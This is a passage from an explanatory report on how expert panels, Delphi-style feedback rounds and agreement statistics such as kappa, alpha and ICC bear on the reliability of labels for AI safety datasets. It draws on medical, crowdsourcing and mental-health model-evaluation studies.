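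*Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes this remote procedure with a panel that also had to tell diabetic retinopathy from similar diseases. The three specialists labelled all 499 photographs independently and agreed on 329. They then took turns reviewing the other 170. At each turn, the specialist wrote an explanation in a shared discussion thread and could revise the label. Reviews of a photograph ended when all three agreed or after 15 reviews, five per specialist. This is fairly close to Delphi with written reasons, except that the specialists saw full comments instead of an organiser's summary and returned only to disputed items.

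The four remote panels' grades closely matched those of the in-person panel, with weighted kappas from 0.921 to 0.963, where each disagreement counts by the square of its distance on the scale. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the majority vote had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the final grades of the same three people. The photographs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that adjudicated grades don't depend much on which specialists are on the panel. If the most persuasive member usually decided the grade, the panels should have differed more. The panels could still share an error from their common training.

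Two of the remote panels also used a rubric based on specific features of the photograph. They needed fewer rounds to agree than the panels that discussed only overall severity, and they matched the in-person panel about as closely.

Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues also tested whether the discussions would help people outside the panel. They sorted the 170 disputes by cause. In one, the specialist had to switch on a colour filter in the viewing software to see new vessels growing around the optic disc. They then gave ten less specialised eye-care professionals 36 difficult photographs to label. All ten learned which of their labels were wrong, and some also read the specialists' discussions of those photographs. On 36 new photographs that had been disputed for the same reasons, those who had read the discussions were significantly more accurate on one of the four diseases than those who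 hadn't. This is modest evidence that the specialists had exchanged real information, because the readers hadn't taken part in the discussions and were under no pressure to agree with a majority. However, their accuracy was measured against the same specialists' consensus.

Researchers who test language models in medicine now use shorter versions of adjudication. In a 2026 study of advice on thyroid eye disease, *Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling*, two ophthalmologists rated five models' answers to 35 questions. If their scores differed by two or more points, they discussed the answer using the written scoring guide. If they still disagreed, a third expert decided. The study calculates kappa from the scores before discussion, so that it measures independent agreement, and compares the models on the scores after discussion.

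A third expert who settles a disagreement may have less evidence than the two who disagreed. In another 2026 study, *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two specialists in gum disease resolved five disputed cases by discussion and sent the other seven, which were the hardest, to a colleague. The specialists had seen the full charts and X-rays, but for data-protection reasons their colleague saw only the written summaries given to the language models.

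### Arguments about questions with an official answer

Crowd workers have revised labels on text that has an outside answer. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence states that a person lived in a certain place. Under the task's complex official guidelines, working in a city does not count as living there, but holding national office counts as living in the country. One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state", and an accurate worker reasoned that a man with a secretary of state must be the president and so must have lived in the United States.

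In MicroTalk, a worker answers a question, may have to justify the answer, and may then read an argument for the opposite answer and decide whether to switch. Workers never see how many others chose each answer. Drapeau and colleagues tested these steps on sentences they had chosen for their difficulty. Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, and those who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time.

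More than half of this gain came before the workers had read anyone else's argument. Workers who had to justify their answers were right 66% of the time on their first answers. Having to explain themselves may have made them think harder, though Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the extra work put off weaker workers. The counterarguments they read next were also unusually good, because Drapeau and colleagues took them from the workers with the best records on questions with known answers. The makers of a safety dataset could select counterarguments this way only if they already had some trusted labels.

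Workers had trouble telling good arguments from bad ones. In an early prototype, almost as many switched from a right answer to a wrong one as corrected a mistake. Drapeau and colleagues also compared counterarguments they wrote themselves with ones written by workers. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading the researchers' arguments and 20% of the time after reading other workers', but about the same share of changes led to the correct answer in both cases. On a safety panel, an articulate expert could similarly persuade colleagues who can't check a claim to change their ratings more often, without making those changes more likely to be correct.

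Drapeau and colleagues responded by selecting workers whose justifications scored as more complex on a standard readability formula. These workers reached 78% after reconsidering. The full procedure reached 84%, compared with 64% for the best method of combining independent answers at the same cost and 58% for a simple majority. Adding more independent workers hardly helped, because the majority stayed wrong on many of these sentences.

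Workers who read a written counterargument can't question the person who wrote it. In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019), workers instead argued back and forth in real time. Chen and colleagues report a gain of 16.7 percentage points on the same kind of task, compared with 6.8 for earlier argumentation systems. On puzzles based on the word game Codenames, which have many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Classic Delphi is more like MicroTalk than Cicero, because participants receive each other's reasons only between rounds.

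### Which disagreements people can resolve

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, compared discussing a disagreement with only seeing that others disagree. They borrowed anonymity and rounds from Delphi but did not filter what workers told one another. Workers labelled texts alone, then joined groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion under pseudonyms, each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable".

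Twenty-four other workers reconsidered their labels without learning anything about the others, and 26 reconsidered after seeing who disagreed with them but without discussion. On sentences with a known answer, neither group improved detectably. The workers who discussed the sentences became significantly more accurate and did better than both of these groups. The comparison groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from seeing who disagreed, but the result gives little support to a labelling round in which raters see only a tally.

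It also seems to conflict with Dalkey's finding that sharing reasons did not help students answer almanac questions. The likely difference is that the students could offer only more guesses, while a worker who points to a phrase in a sentence or a line in the guidelines gives the group something to check. Workers in the discussion groups said they had settled cases by pointing out details that others had missed and by returning to the definition of "lived in".

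Workers discussed the sentences about where people had lived or died, for which written definitions existed, and Amazon reviews that they had to label as sarcastic or not without a formal definition. Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence in the text. When a group agreed on a case with a known correct answer, it was more likely to be right if members blamed the disagreement on missing context and less likely if they thought the case needed more expertise. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so they may have called a case subjective because their group had failed to agree.

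Surprisingly, groups were no less likely to agree about sarcasm than about the sentences with clear definitions. The estimated likelihood was slightly higher for sarcasm, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because workers had been promised a bonus for each case on which everyone in the group chose the correct answer, which rewards agreement even when no correct answer exists. Groups split two to one were about as likely to adopt the majority's answer as to end any other way, including without agreement.

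### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

A panel's scores can vary because individual raters are unsure or because they confidently disagree. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured these two causes separately and tried a different remedy for each. One of their tasks was to rate the toxicity of 50 comments by editors on Wikipedia's discussion pages, so this experiment resembles safety labelling more than the others described here.

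Instead of a single score, each rater marked the lowest and highest ratings they would accept for a comment, l and u. Ambiguity is the average width of these ranges, u − l. Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap. For each pair of raters i and j, it starts from the share of i's range that j's range covers:

overlap = length of the shared stretch / (u<sub>i</sub> − l<sub>i</sub>)

Wide ranges overlap more by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected overlap is roughly the width of rater j's range, so the disagreement between raters i and j is that width minus the actual overlap. Chen and Zhang sum this over all the other raters and then average over i. A positive score means the ranges overlap less than expected by chance.

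In the hypothetical cases below, a dataset that stored only the median of the raters' midpoints would give both comments the same label.

| | Both raters sure, but opposed | Both raters unsure, but alike |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's range | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Second rater's range | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Median of the midpoints | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguity | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Disagreement | 0.2 | −0.4 |

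To reduce ambiguity, raters saw the comment to which the editor was replying. One of the editors' comments, "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol", is easier to judge if the rater knows what the other person had asked. To reduce disagreement, small groups of raters rated a comment, saw one another's ranges, discussed them in a chat and proposed a general guideline that would prevent similar disputes. This produced five new guidelines for the toxicity task, including "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

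Chen and Zhang then recruited new workers to rate the comments with the context or guidelines the groups had added. Unlike Delphi panelists, these workers had no earlier ratings to revise and saw no one else's scores, so any narrowing in the ratings can't come from anchoring on the median or wanting to match the group.

Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth. These figures probably overstate both effects. Each tenth was five of the 50 comments, and Chen and Zhang picked them because their first scores were extreme. Five new raters per comment would tend to give less extreme scores even if nothing had changed. Comparing the two remedies on the same comments is a fairer test. For each problem, the targeted remedy differed significantly from the original condition and the other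 remedy did not, but the two remedies did not differ significantly from each other.

Across all 50 comments, context still reduced average ambiguity, while average disagreement rose by 3.5%, which was not significant by Chen and Zhang's standard. They suggest that understanding the context made raters realize they disagreed about what toxicity means. The guidelines had no significant effect across all the comments. In a simulation, choosing context or guidelines for each comment based on its first scores lowered both average ambiguity and average disagreement, but not significantly.

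The guidelines may have helped so little because of their wording. The rule about policies applies to few comments. Another rule says that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but raters must still decide what is condescending. Chen and Zhang also did not test whether the new ratings were more correct. A rule that exempts all attacks on policies would make raters agree more whether or not it was a good rule.

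In a larger project, described in *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), two small groups of raters labelled 11,973 online comments for qualities such as moral outrage, respect and alienation (language that treats opponents as inferior or less human). The raters helped refine the definitions during training, then labelled alone and met weekly to discuss difficult examples. The paper reports higher agreement than with traditional methods, but again there was no outside check on the labels.

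Their pilot studies suggest that part of such a gain can come without discussion among raters. Crowd workers rating in isolation reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09 to 0.25, depending on the quality they were rating. After the researchers rewrote the definitions, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 in a second pilot. Agreement was still low, but it improved for almost every quality.

### Harm ratings that a second look can settle

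Some disputes about harm arise because raters overlook a detail, as when doctors grading retinal images miss a microaneurysm. One rater may notice that a long reasoning trace gives a working recipe before the model refuses, or that the advice on leftover rice ignores the toxin. The others can then check by rereading the trace or looking up the facts about rice.

Discussion helps more with such items than with the eye photographs if fewer raters notice the problem. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 30% chance of spotting a hidden danger. A majority vote would catch it 22% of the time, but at least one rater would notice it 66% of the time. If a rater who notices the danger always convinces the others, discussion would catch three times as many dangers as a majority vote.

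The same calculation shows why the other raters must be able to check a rater's claim of danger. If each of three raters has a 10% chance of seeing a danger in a harmless answer, a majority vote mislabels about 3% of harmless answers, but at least one rater raises a false alarm on 27% of them. Discussion improves the labels only if the group accepts the true alarms and rejects most of the false ones. The retina specialists could go back to the photograph. Many workers in the MicroTalk prototype had the sentence and the rules in front of them and still failed to make the distinction.

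Raters may also lack information that they can't get by rereading the item. For example, whether a question about medication doses is dangerous can depend on who is asking. Earlier messages in the conversation might help, as the parent comments did on Wikipedia, but if the dataset doesn't include them, raters can only argue over their assumptions.

Raters won't settle a difference in values by looking at an item again either, such as whether adults should be free to take small risks with leftovers. They may still agree on a score of 5, just as many groups agreed about sarcasm without a definition of it.

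## Does agreement after feedback show that labels are reliable?

Makers of labelled datasets usually report an agreement coefficient as evidence that their labels are reliable. They reason that if several people judge the same items separately and mostly choose the same labels, other qualified people would probably choose them too. This reasoning no longer holds once the raters have seen one another's answers. A coefficient calculated after a Delphi round still measures how similar the ratings are, but the raters may agree because they understood the items in the same way or because they all saw the same median.

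### What an agreement coefficient assumes

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, set out the conditions for calculating a reliability coefficient. Different observers must apply the same instructions to the same items, working independently of one another. The items should be a random sample of the data, or close to one. The observers should also be "common enough to be found elsewhere", because nobody can repeat a procedure that depends on a few particular people. If these conditions hold, high agreement suggests that a new set of observers would produce much the same data.

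Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, adds that coders should not communicate about the task and should have no guidance beyond the written instructions. He writes that some practices make agreement "deceptively higher" without making the data easier to reproduce. They include choosing coders who know each other well, training them thoroughly without documenting the training, letting them discuss how to read the instructions, and settling doubtful cases by consensus. A Delphi round breaks his rule by design, because it is meant to let raters learn from one another's answers.

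Krippendorff accepts that coders may reach shared understandings while a project is being developed, provided someone can pass these on to people elsewhere. If raters agree in discussion that attacks on a policy are not toxic, the organiser can add that rule to the manual and give the manual to new raters. Agreement among the new raters would then be evidence that the rule works.

Kappa and similar coefficients also assume that raters choose independently. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that these coefficients estimate chance agreement by multiplying the two raters' shares of items in each category, then adding the products. Suppose one rater labels answers harmful or harmless by tossing a coin, and another copies the labels. The formula gives a chance agreement of about 50%, the raters agree on 100%, and kappa is 1, although the labels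 have nothing to do with the answers. If each rater had tossed their own coin, kappa would be about 0.

Hayes and Krippendorff also object to Cohen's kappa because it can be higher when raters disagree systematically. Suppose two raters agree on the labels for 60 of 100 answers. If each marks 50 answers as harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.20. If a strict rater marks 70 and a lenient one marks 30, chance agreement falls to 42% and kappa rises to 0.31, even though all 40 disagreements now go in the same direction. Krippendorff's alpha pools the two raters' labels before estimating chance agreement, so it is about 0.20 in both cases. Alpha is therefore better for safety labels, where raters often differ in strictness. But neither coefficient corrects for raters seeing each other's labels.

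### A perfect kappa with unchanged accuracy

Suppose two raters label 100 answers, half of them harmful. Each rater is right 80% of the time on harmful and harmless answers alike, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64 answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68. Each marks 50 answers as harmful, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

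The raters then see each other's labels, and on each of the 32 disputed answers one of them, chosen at random, switches to the other's label. They now agree on all 100 answers, and kappa is 1. But the correct label is kept in only half of the disputes, so the final labels are correct on 64 + 16 = 80 answers, the same number that each rater got right alone.

Feedback improves the labels only if the rater with the better reasons tends to win disputes. With two possible labels, one rater is right in every dispute. If the correct label wins with probability q, the final labels are 64 + 32q percent accurate.

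| | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 68% | 0.36 | 80% |
| After feedback, q = 0.25 | 100% | 1 | 72% |
| After feedback, q = 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| After feedback, q = 0.75 | 100% | 1 | 88% |
| After feedback, q = 1 | 100% | 1 | 96% |

The value of the round depends entirely on q, which can't be inferred from agreement or kappa. If the mistaken rater is more confident or writes more persuasively, q can be below one half. In the early MicroTalk prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer as corrected a wrong one, which suggests that q was not far above one half. Even if q is 1, the four answers that both raters got wrong stay wrong, because the raters never discussed them.

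Before feedback, by contrast, kappa contains information about accuracy. If half the items are harmful and two raters make independent errors at the same rate, kappa equals (2a − 1)², where a is each rater's accuracy. A kappa of 0.36 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 80%, assuming the raters do better than chance. Applying the same formula after feedback would give an accuracy of 100% for labels that might be only 72% correct. Real raters share some errors even in the first round, so the formula tends to overestimate their accuracy there too.

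Disagreement that remains after feedback is more informative than agreement. Raters who still differ have had a chance to correct misreadings and have felt some pressure to conform, so their disagreement is more likely to come from the item, the policy or their values than from a mistake.

### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Nine raters who agree can look like nine separate pieces of evidence. If their errors are correlated, they are worth fewer. For n equally accurate raters whose errors have a correlation of r between each pair, the effective number of independent raters is:

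n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. When errors are independent, averaging n ratings divides the error variance by n. When errors are correlated, they only partly cancel, so averaging divides the variance by the smaller number given above. Nine raters count as five independent raters when r = 0.1, but as only 1.8 when r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, hiring more raters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, or 2.

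Errors can be correlated before anyone sees feedback. Raters who trained in the same specialty may all overlook the same danger, and an ambiguous sentence in a policy can mislead everyone who reads it. Feedback then adds to the correlation. Suppose nine raters start with independent errors and each moves halfway towards the panel's mean. The correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.25. The mean does not move, so it is as accurate as before, but the standard deviation of the ratings halves. Anyone who calculates a margin of error from the new ratings as if they were independent will get half the true margin.

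Votes have a similar problem. The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If members vote independently and each has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if nine raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time.

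If eight of the nine copy the ninth, the majority is right only 80% of the time. An intermediate case is a panel whose members all copy one rater on a random half of the items and judge the rest independently, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. Their majority is right 89% of the time, about as often as a majority of three independent raters. Even a very large panel of this kind would not get above 90%. (The effective number of 1.8 is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes.)

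The theorem also implies that when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, adding independent votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of a hidden danger that each rater has a 30% chance of spotting, a majority vote of three raters would catch it 22% of the time, and a majority vote of nine only 10%.

### Spread and error before and after feedback

Agreement within a group was only a weak sign of accuracy when Dalkey tested it on his students' first answers to almanac questions. He compared the standard deviation of the answers with the error of the group's median. For individual questions the correlation was 0.26, so the spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error. The steady rise in error with spread, mentioned earlier, appeared only when he averaged over many questions with a similar spread.

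The spread of first-round answers is therefore useful for comparing batches of questions but gives little information about any single question. If safety ratings behave the same way, a dataset's makers could expect fewer wrong labels among items whose first ratings were close together, but they could not conclude that a particular label was right just because nine people had chosen it.

Dalkey also calculated how large the errors would have been if the students' answers had been scattered at random around the truth. The actual errors were larger, so the students in a group must have tended to miss in the same direction before they saw any feedback. Shared error of this kind reduces the effective number of raters.

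Because the error for a given spread was larger after feedback, Dalkey concluded that the link between agreement and accuracy "needs modification when the agreement results from convergence". As the example of the nine raters shows, when everyone moves halfway to the mean, the spread halves but the panel's error stays the same, so the error for a given spread doubles. A developer who estimated the error for a given spread from first-round data and applied that estimate to second-round ratings would therefore be overconfident.

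### How studies define consensus

Many Delphi studies report that the panel reached consensus rather than giving an agreement coefficient. Consensus usually means that the share of members giving similar answers passed some threshold. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 such studies and found thresholds from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. An earlier review of 100 randomly chosen Delphi studies, cited in *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention*, also found a median of 75%.

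The same percentage of agreement can mean different things because studies count agreement differently. Of the 287 studies, 45% counted ratings at neighbouring points on the scale as agreement, 14% counted only ratings at a single point, and 12% did not make clear what they counted. Schifano and Niederberger had already excluded 194 others because it was unclear whether they met the definition of a Delphi study or how they had determined consensus. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture and its organisational facilitators*, a 2026 plan for a Delphi study of Norwegian nursing staff, states that there is still no generally accepted definition of consensus.

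RAND panels have used several rules to define agreement and disagreement, according to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*. Some rules for agreement require all ratings to fall in the same third of the 9-point scale, while others accept any three-point range. Some ignore an extreme rating. Disagreement can mean that one panellist chose 1 and another chose 9, or only that at least one rating fell in the lowest third and at least one in the highest.

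Suppose nine raters score the harmfulness of an answer 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8. The verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Consensus if at least 75% of ratings are from 7 to 9 | Consensus (78%) |
| Consensus if at least 80% of ratings are from 7 to 9 | No consensus |
| Agreement if all ratings are in the same third of the scale | No agreement |
| Agreement if all ratings are within any three-point range, ignoring the most extreme one | Agreement |
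| Disagreement if there are ratings in both the lowest and the highest third | Disagreement |
| Disagreement only if there is both a 1 and a 9 | No disagreement |

A percentage threshold also doesn't correct for chance agreement, which matters most on small panels. If four people label an answer harmful or harmless by tossing coins, they will meet a 75% threshold, with at least three agreeing, 62.5% of the time. Nine coin-tossers would meet it 18% of the time, and 26 would meet it about 1% of the time. The median panel in the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed had 26 members in its last round, but the smallest had three. A safety project that copied the usual threshold with only four raters per item would declare consensus on many items by chance.

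The scale and the feedback can affect the result too. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of 3-, 5- and 9-point scales in which a 75% threshold produced the most consensus on the 9-point scale and the least on the 5-point scale. This was partly because the researchers counted different numbers of points as agreement. In another experiment they cite, participants were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed agreement above 75%. Narrowly passing the threshold in one round may therefore increase agreement on an item in the next.

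Agreement coefficients also depend on choices, though these are at least explicit. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five observers judged whether 40 newspaper articles presented a political challenger as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Treating these ratings as points on a scale gave an alpha of 0.76, while treating them as unrelated categories gave 0.48. The figures differ because most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, which count as small disagreements on a scale but as complete ones between unrelated categories. Here 0.76 is the right figure because the categories have an order. The calculation for unrelated categories may be more relevant if a safety policy attaches different consequences to "mild harm" and "moderate harm".

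### Comparing separate panels

When the procedure includes feedback, the way to test reliability is to repeat the whole procedure with a second panel. Although members of each panel influence one another, the two panels are independent if neither sees the other's answers. A coefficient that compares their final labels therefore meets the condition set by Hayes and Krippendorff.

Larger panels will probably agree with each other more closely. In Dalkey's randomly drawn groups, described earlier, the correlation between medians rose roughly linearly as group size increased from three to eleven. These groups existed only on paper, so the result shows the effect of pooling answers, not of exchanging feedback. Dalkey also compared real groups that had rated their confidence on the same twenty questions. The correlations between the groups' average ratings ranged from 0.60 to 0.95 and averaged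 0.81, so separate groups largely agreed about which questions they were unsure of.

Sackman complained in 1974 that no one had reported repeating a Delphi study later with an independent panel. He argued that researchers should measure reliability on first-round answers, because later answers are no longer independent. He criticised Dalkey for not doing this, although the coefficients he was criticising came from the first round. Sackman did discuss one comparison in which two separate groups of experts forecast the dates of 55 developments. For events expected before 1990, the difference between the groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Another researcher had called this highly consistent, but Sackman replied that it implied an uncertainty of about seven years in either direction for events expected within twenty years.

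The best-known replication of the RAND/UCLA method, *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998), is much more thorough. The researchers set up three panels to rate coronary surgery and related procedures, and three to rate hysterectomy. They drew each panel's nine members at random from experts nominated by medical societies, while keeping a mix of specialties. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios without contact with one another.

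For 94 to 96% of scenarios, any two of the coronary panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate, but the three-way kappa was only 0.52. If the panels were equally strict, these figures imply that each rated only about 5 or 6% of scenarios as inappropriate. Two panels would then have agreed on fewer than half of the scenarios that at least one of them called inappropriate.

On hysterectomy, the panels agreed on 70 to 88% of scenarios, but kappa was almost the same, at 0.51. Fitch and colleagues cited this study for weaker agreement about hysterectomy. The difference in percentages is clear, but it nearly disappears after correction for chance because the hysterectomy panels called many more scenarios inappropriate.

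The coronary panels did much better at identifying patients for whom a procedure was necessary, with a kappa of 0.83. So a panel can be much more reliable at one end of a scale than at the other. A safety panel might give reproducible labels to harmless answers about cooking but not to borderline medical advice, and a single coefficient for the whole dataset would not show this difference.

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to real patients. The choice of panel could double the proportion of operations classed as inappropriate and change the proportion classed as necessary by 20%. They concluded that the method may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not by itself decide an individual's care. Reference labels in a safety dataset are closer to decisions about individuals, because each label determines whether a model's answer counts as right or wrong.

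In *Conducting Online Expert panels*, Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011) describe a later experiment that compared panels before and after feedback. They recruited 119 researchers and practitioners to help define "continuous quality improvement", a term for certain efforts to improve health care, and randomly assigned them to four online panels, balancing the two professions. The panellists rated the importance of eleven possible features of the definition, saw their panel's medians and quartiles, discussed the results anonymously and rated the features again. A feature counted as important if more than two thirds of a panel rated it above 3 on a 5-point scale.

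Ratings became closer within the panels in 36 of 43 comparisons, but the panels did not agree more with each other. In the first round, all four panels agreed on seven features, rating four as important and three as not important. After feedback they agreed on only five, and the four-way kappa was 0.36. Some of this decline is probably because the panels were small. For example, one panel stopped counting a feature as important when its support fell from 8 of 12 people to 6 of 10. The experiment is weak evidence that feedback makes panels disagree more, but it clearly shows that agreement can increase within panels without the panels reaching the same answer.

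Two of the four panels agreed with each other on all eleven features after feedback. If Khodyakov and colleagues had run only those two, they would have reported perfect replication. With so few features, agreement between two panels is weak evidence of reliability.

*Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases to Improve the Methods*, a plan for a study comparing two online panels, notes that reproducibility is "rarely better than moderate" both online and in person. It accepts a kappa above 0.40 as sufficient. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold for labelled text, and only the coronary panels' ratings of necessary procedures would have passed it. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should ask whether the remaining unreliability is small enough for the data's intended use, not merely whether agreement is better than chance.

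The panels of retina specialists who graded the same eye photographs agreed far more closely, with weighted kappas above 0.92 between panels. Weighted and ordinary kappas are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. The specialists could point to a mark on the photograph, while the panels on surgery had to weigh risks against benefits, often with limited evidence. Safety labels include both kinds of judgement. Separate panels should agree more easily on whether an answer contains working instructions for a weapon than on how harmful a piece of relaxed advice is. Most of the agreement figures published with the safety datasets described earlier measure agreement within one group of raters, so they can't show how large this difference is.

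Reliability also depends on who counts as an equally qualified rater. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999), one panel consisted entirely of ophthalmologists. The other two had members from several specialties, and one of these met in person while the other worked by post. The ophthalmologists rated 0.4% of 2,894 scenarios as inappropriate for cataract surgery, compared with 6.6% and 7.3% on the mixed panels. Because there was only one panel of ophthalmologists, some of the difference could be due to its particular members, but the two mixed panels' figures were close to each other.

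When the researchers applied the ratings to 1,020 actual operations, they classed 92% as appropriate whether they used the ophthalmologists' ratings or those of the mixed panel that had met in person. Few of the real patients had the conditions on which these panels disagreed, so the results looked more reproducible than the ratings of the scenarios. A safety benchmark made up mostly of easy items could similarly make labels look more reproducible than they would be on harder items.

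A second panel of ophthalmologists might have reproduced the first panel's verdicts almost exactly, but as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Ophthalmologists may know better than other doctors when an operation will help, or they may be too ready to recommend the operation they perform. Repeating the exercise with more ophthalmologists can't show which is true. Comparing panels from different backgrounds can at least show that the labels depend on who was asked.

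## What if experts disagree about what counts as harm?

Experts can score the same answer differently because they believe different facts, read the instructions differently or hold different values. A second round of rating can help in each case, but what it can achieve depends on the cause of the disagreement.

### Facts, rules and values

Experts rating the advice about leftover rice could disagree in all three ways: about the toxin, how to apply the scale, and whether adults should be free to take small risks.

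When raters disagree about a fact, a round in which they give reasons can settle the dispute if one of them has evidence the others can check, as the specialists did with the eye photographs. Another round only pools guesses if nobody on the panel can know the answer, as with the question of whether a distressed stranger will act on what a chatbot tells them.

If experts disagree about what a rule means, such as whether a dosing schedule counts as forbidden "medical advice", a Delphi round can reveal that they read it differently. The policy's owner should settle the question, rather than the panel by vote, because the owner can say what the rule means and rewrite it. If the raters agree on a reading but nobody writes it down, the next panel will face the same disagreement.

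A Delphi round can also change raters' values, or at least how they apply them. For example, a rater who hadn't thought about users who live alone may change her score once a colleague mentions them. But when both sides understand each other and still disagree, no evidence is missing, and any later convergence reflects compromise or pressure to conform.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, similarly match sources of disagreement with remedies. Raters who misunderstand the task need better training, an ambiguous policy needs rewriting, and a conflict of values calls for deliberation about how to include the different views. Their scheme has no separate category for factual disagreement.

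Oesterling and colleagues tried the scheme on DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A crowd of 123 raters judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe, and safety experts also labelled it. For each crowd rater, the researchers fitted a few simple rules that predicted that rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as the chatbot changing the subject. They then compared these rules with ones fitted to the experts' labels.

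Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attributed these objections to the policy, which did not specify whether such replies were acceptable.

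Differences in values are harder to identify. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated raters labelled it unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a difference in perspective between groups, but the groups may simply have had different beliefs about whether the advice was risky. They acknowledge that the line between ambiguity and values is also blurry. A principle that asks for outputs encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and making it precise requires choosing whose understanding of those words counts.

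### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, studied this problem in safety data. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 answers.

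Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes calibrating by going through the rating scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences. They then rated all 360 answers independently, without knowing which model had written each one. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on two safety factors (the severity and the likelihood of harm) and six quality factors. The table gives the ICC for each factor, both for a single psychiatrist's scores and for the average of all three.

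| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Every reliability figure for a single psychiatrist is below 0.40, a range Jafari and colleagues call poor. The NOHARM physicians' high concordance is a different statistic, and those physicians scored single medical actions rather than whole conversations with people in distress.

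ICC can be low even when raters' scores are close together, because it also falls when the answers being rated are similar, as answers from four mainstream models may well be. The psychiatrists' scores were about half a point from their shared mean on average.

Experts disagreed more on some topics than on others. The average deviation was 0.602 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues call the greater disagreement about suicide a paradox, because the safety rules for suicide are clearer. They suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a model should be. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points (95%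 confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

After the rating, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and described three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked "could this hurt someone?" about each answer. A generally passed answers that avoided active harm, even if they did little to help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail by making someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances. C said that an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another, and that the model has no information about how isolated the user is or whom they can turn to.

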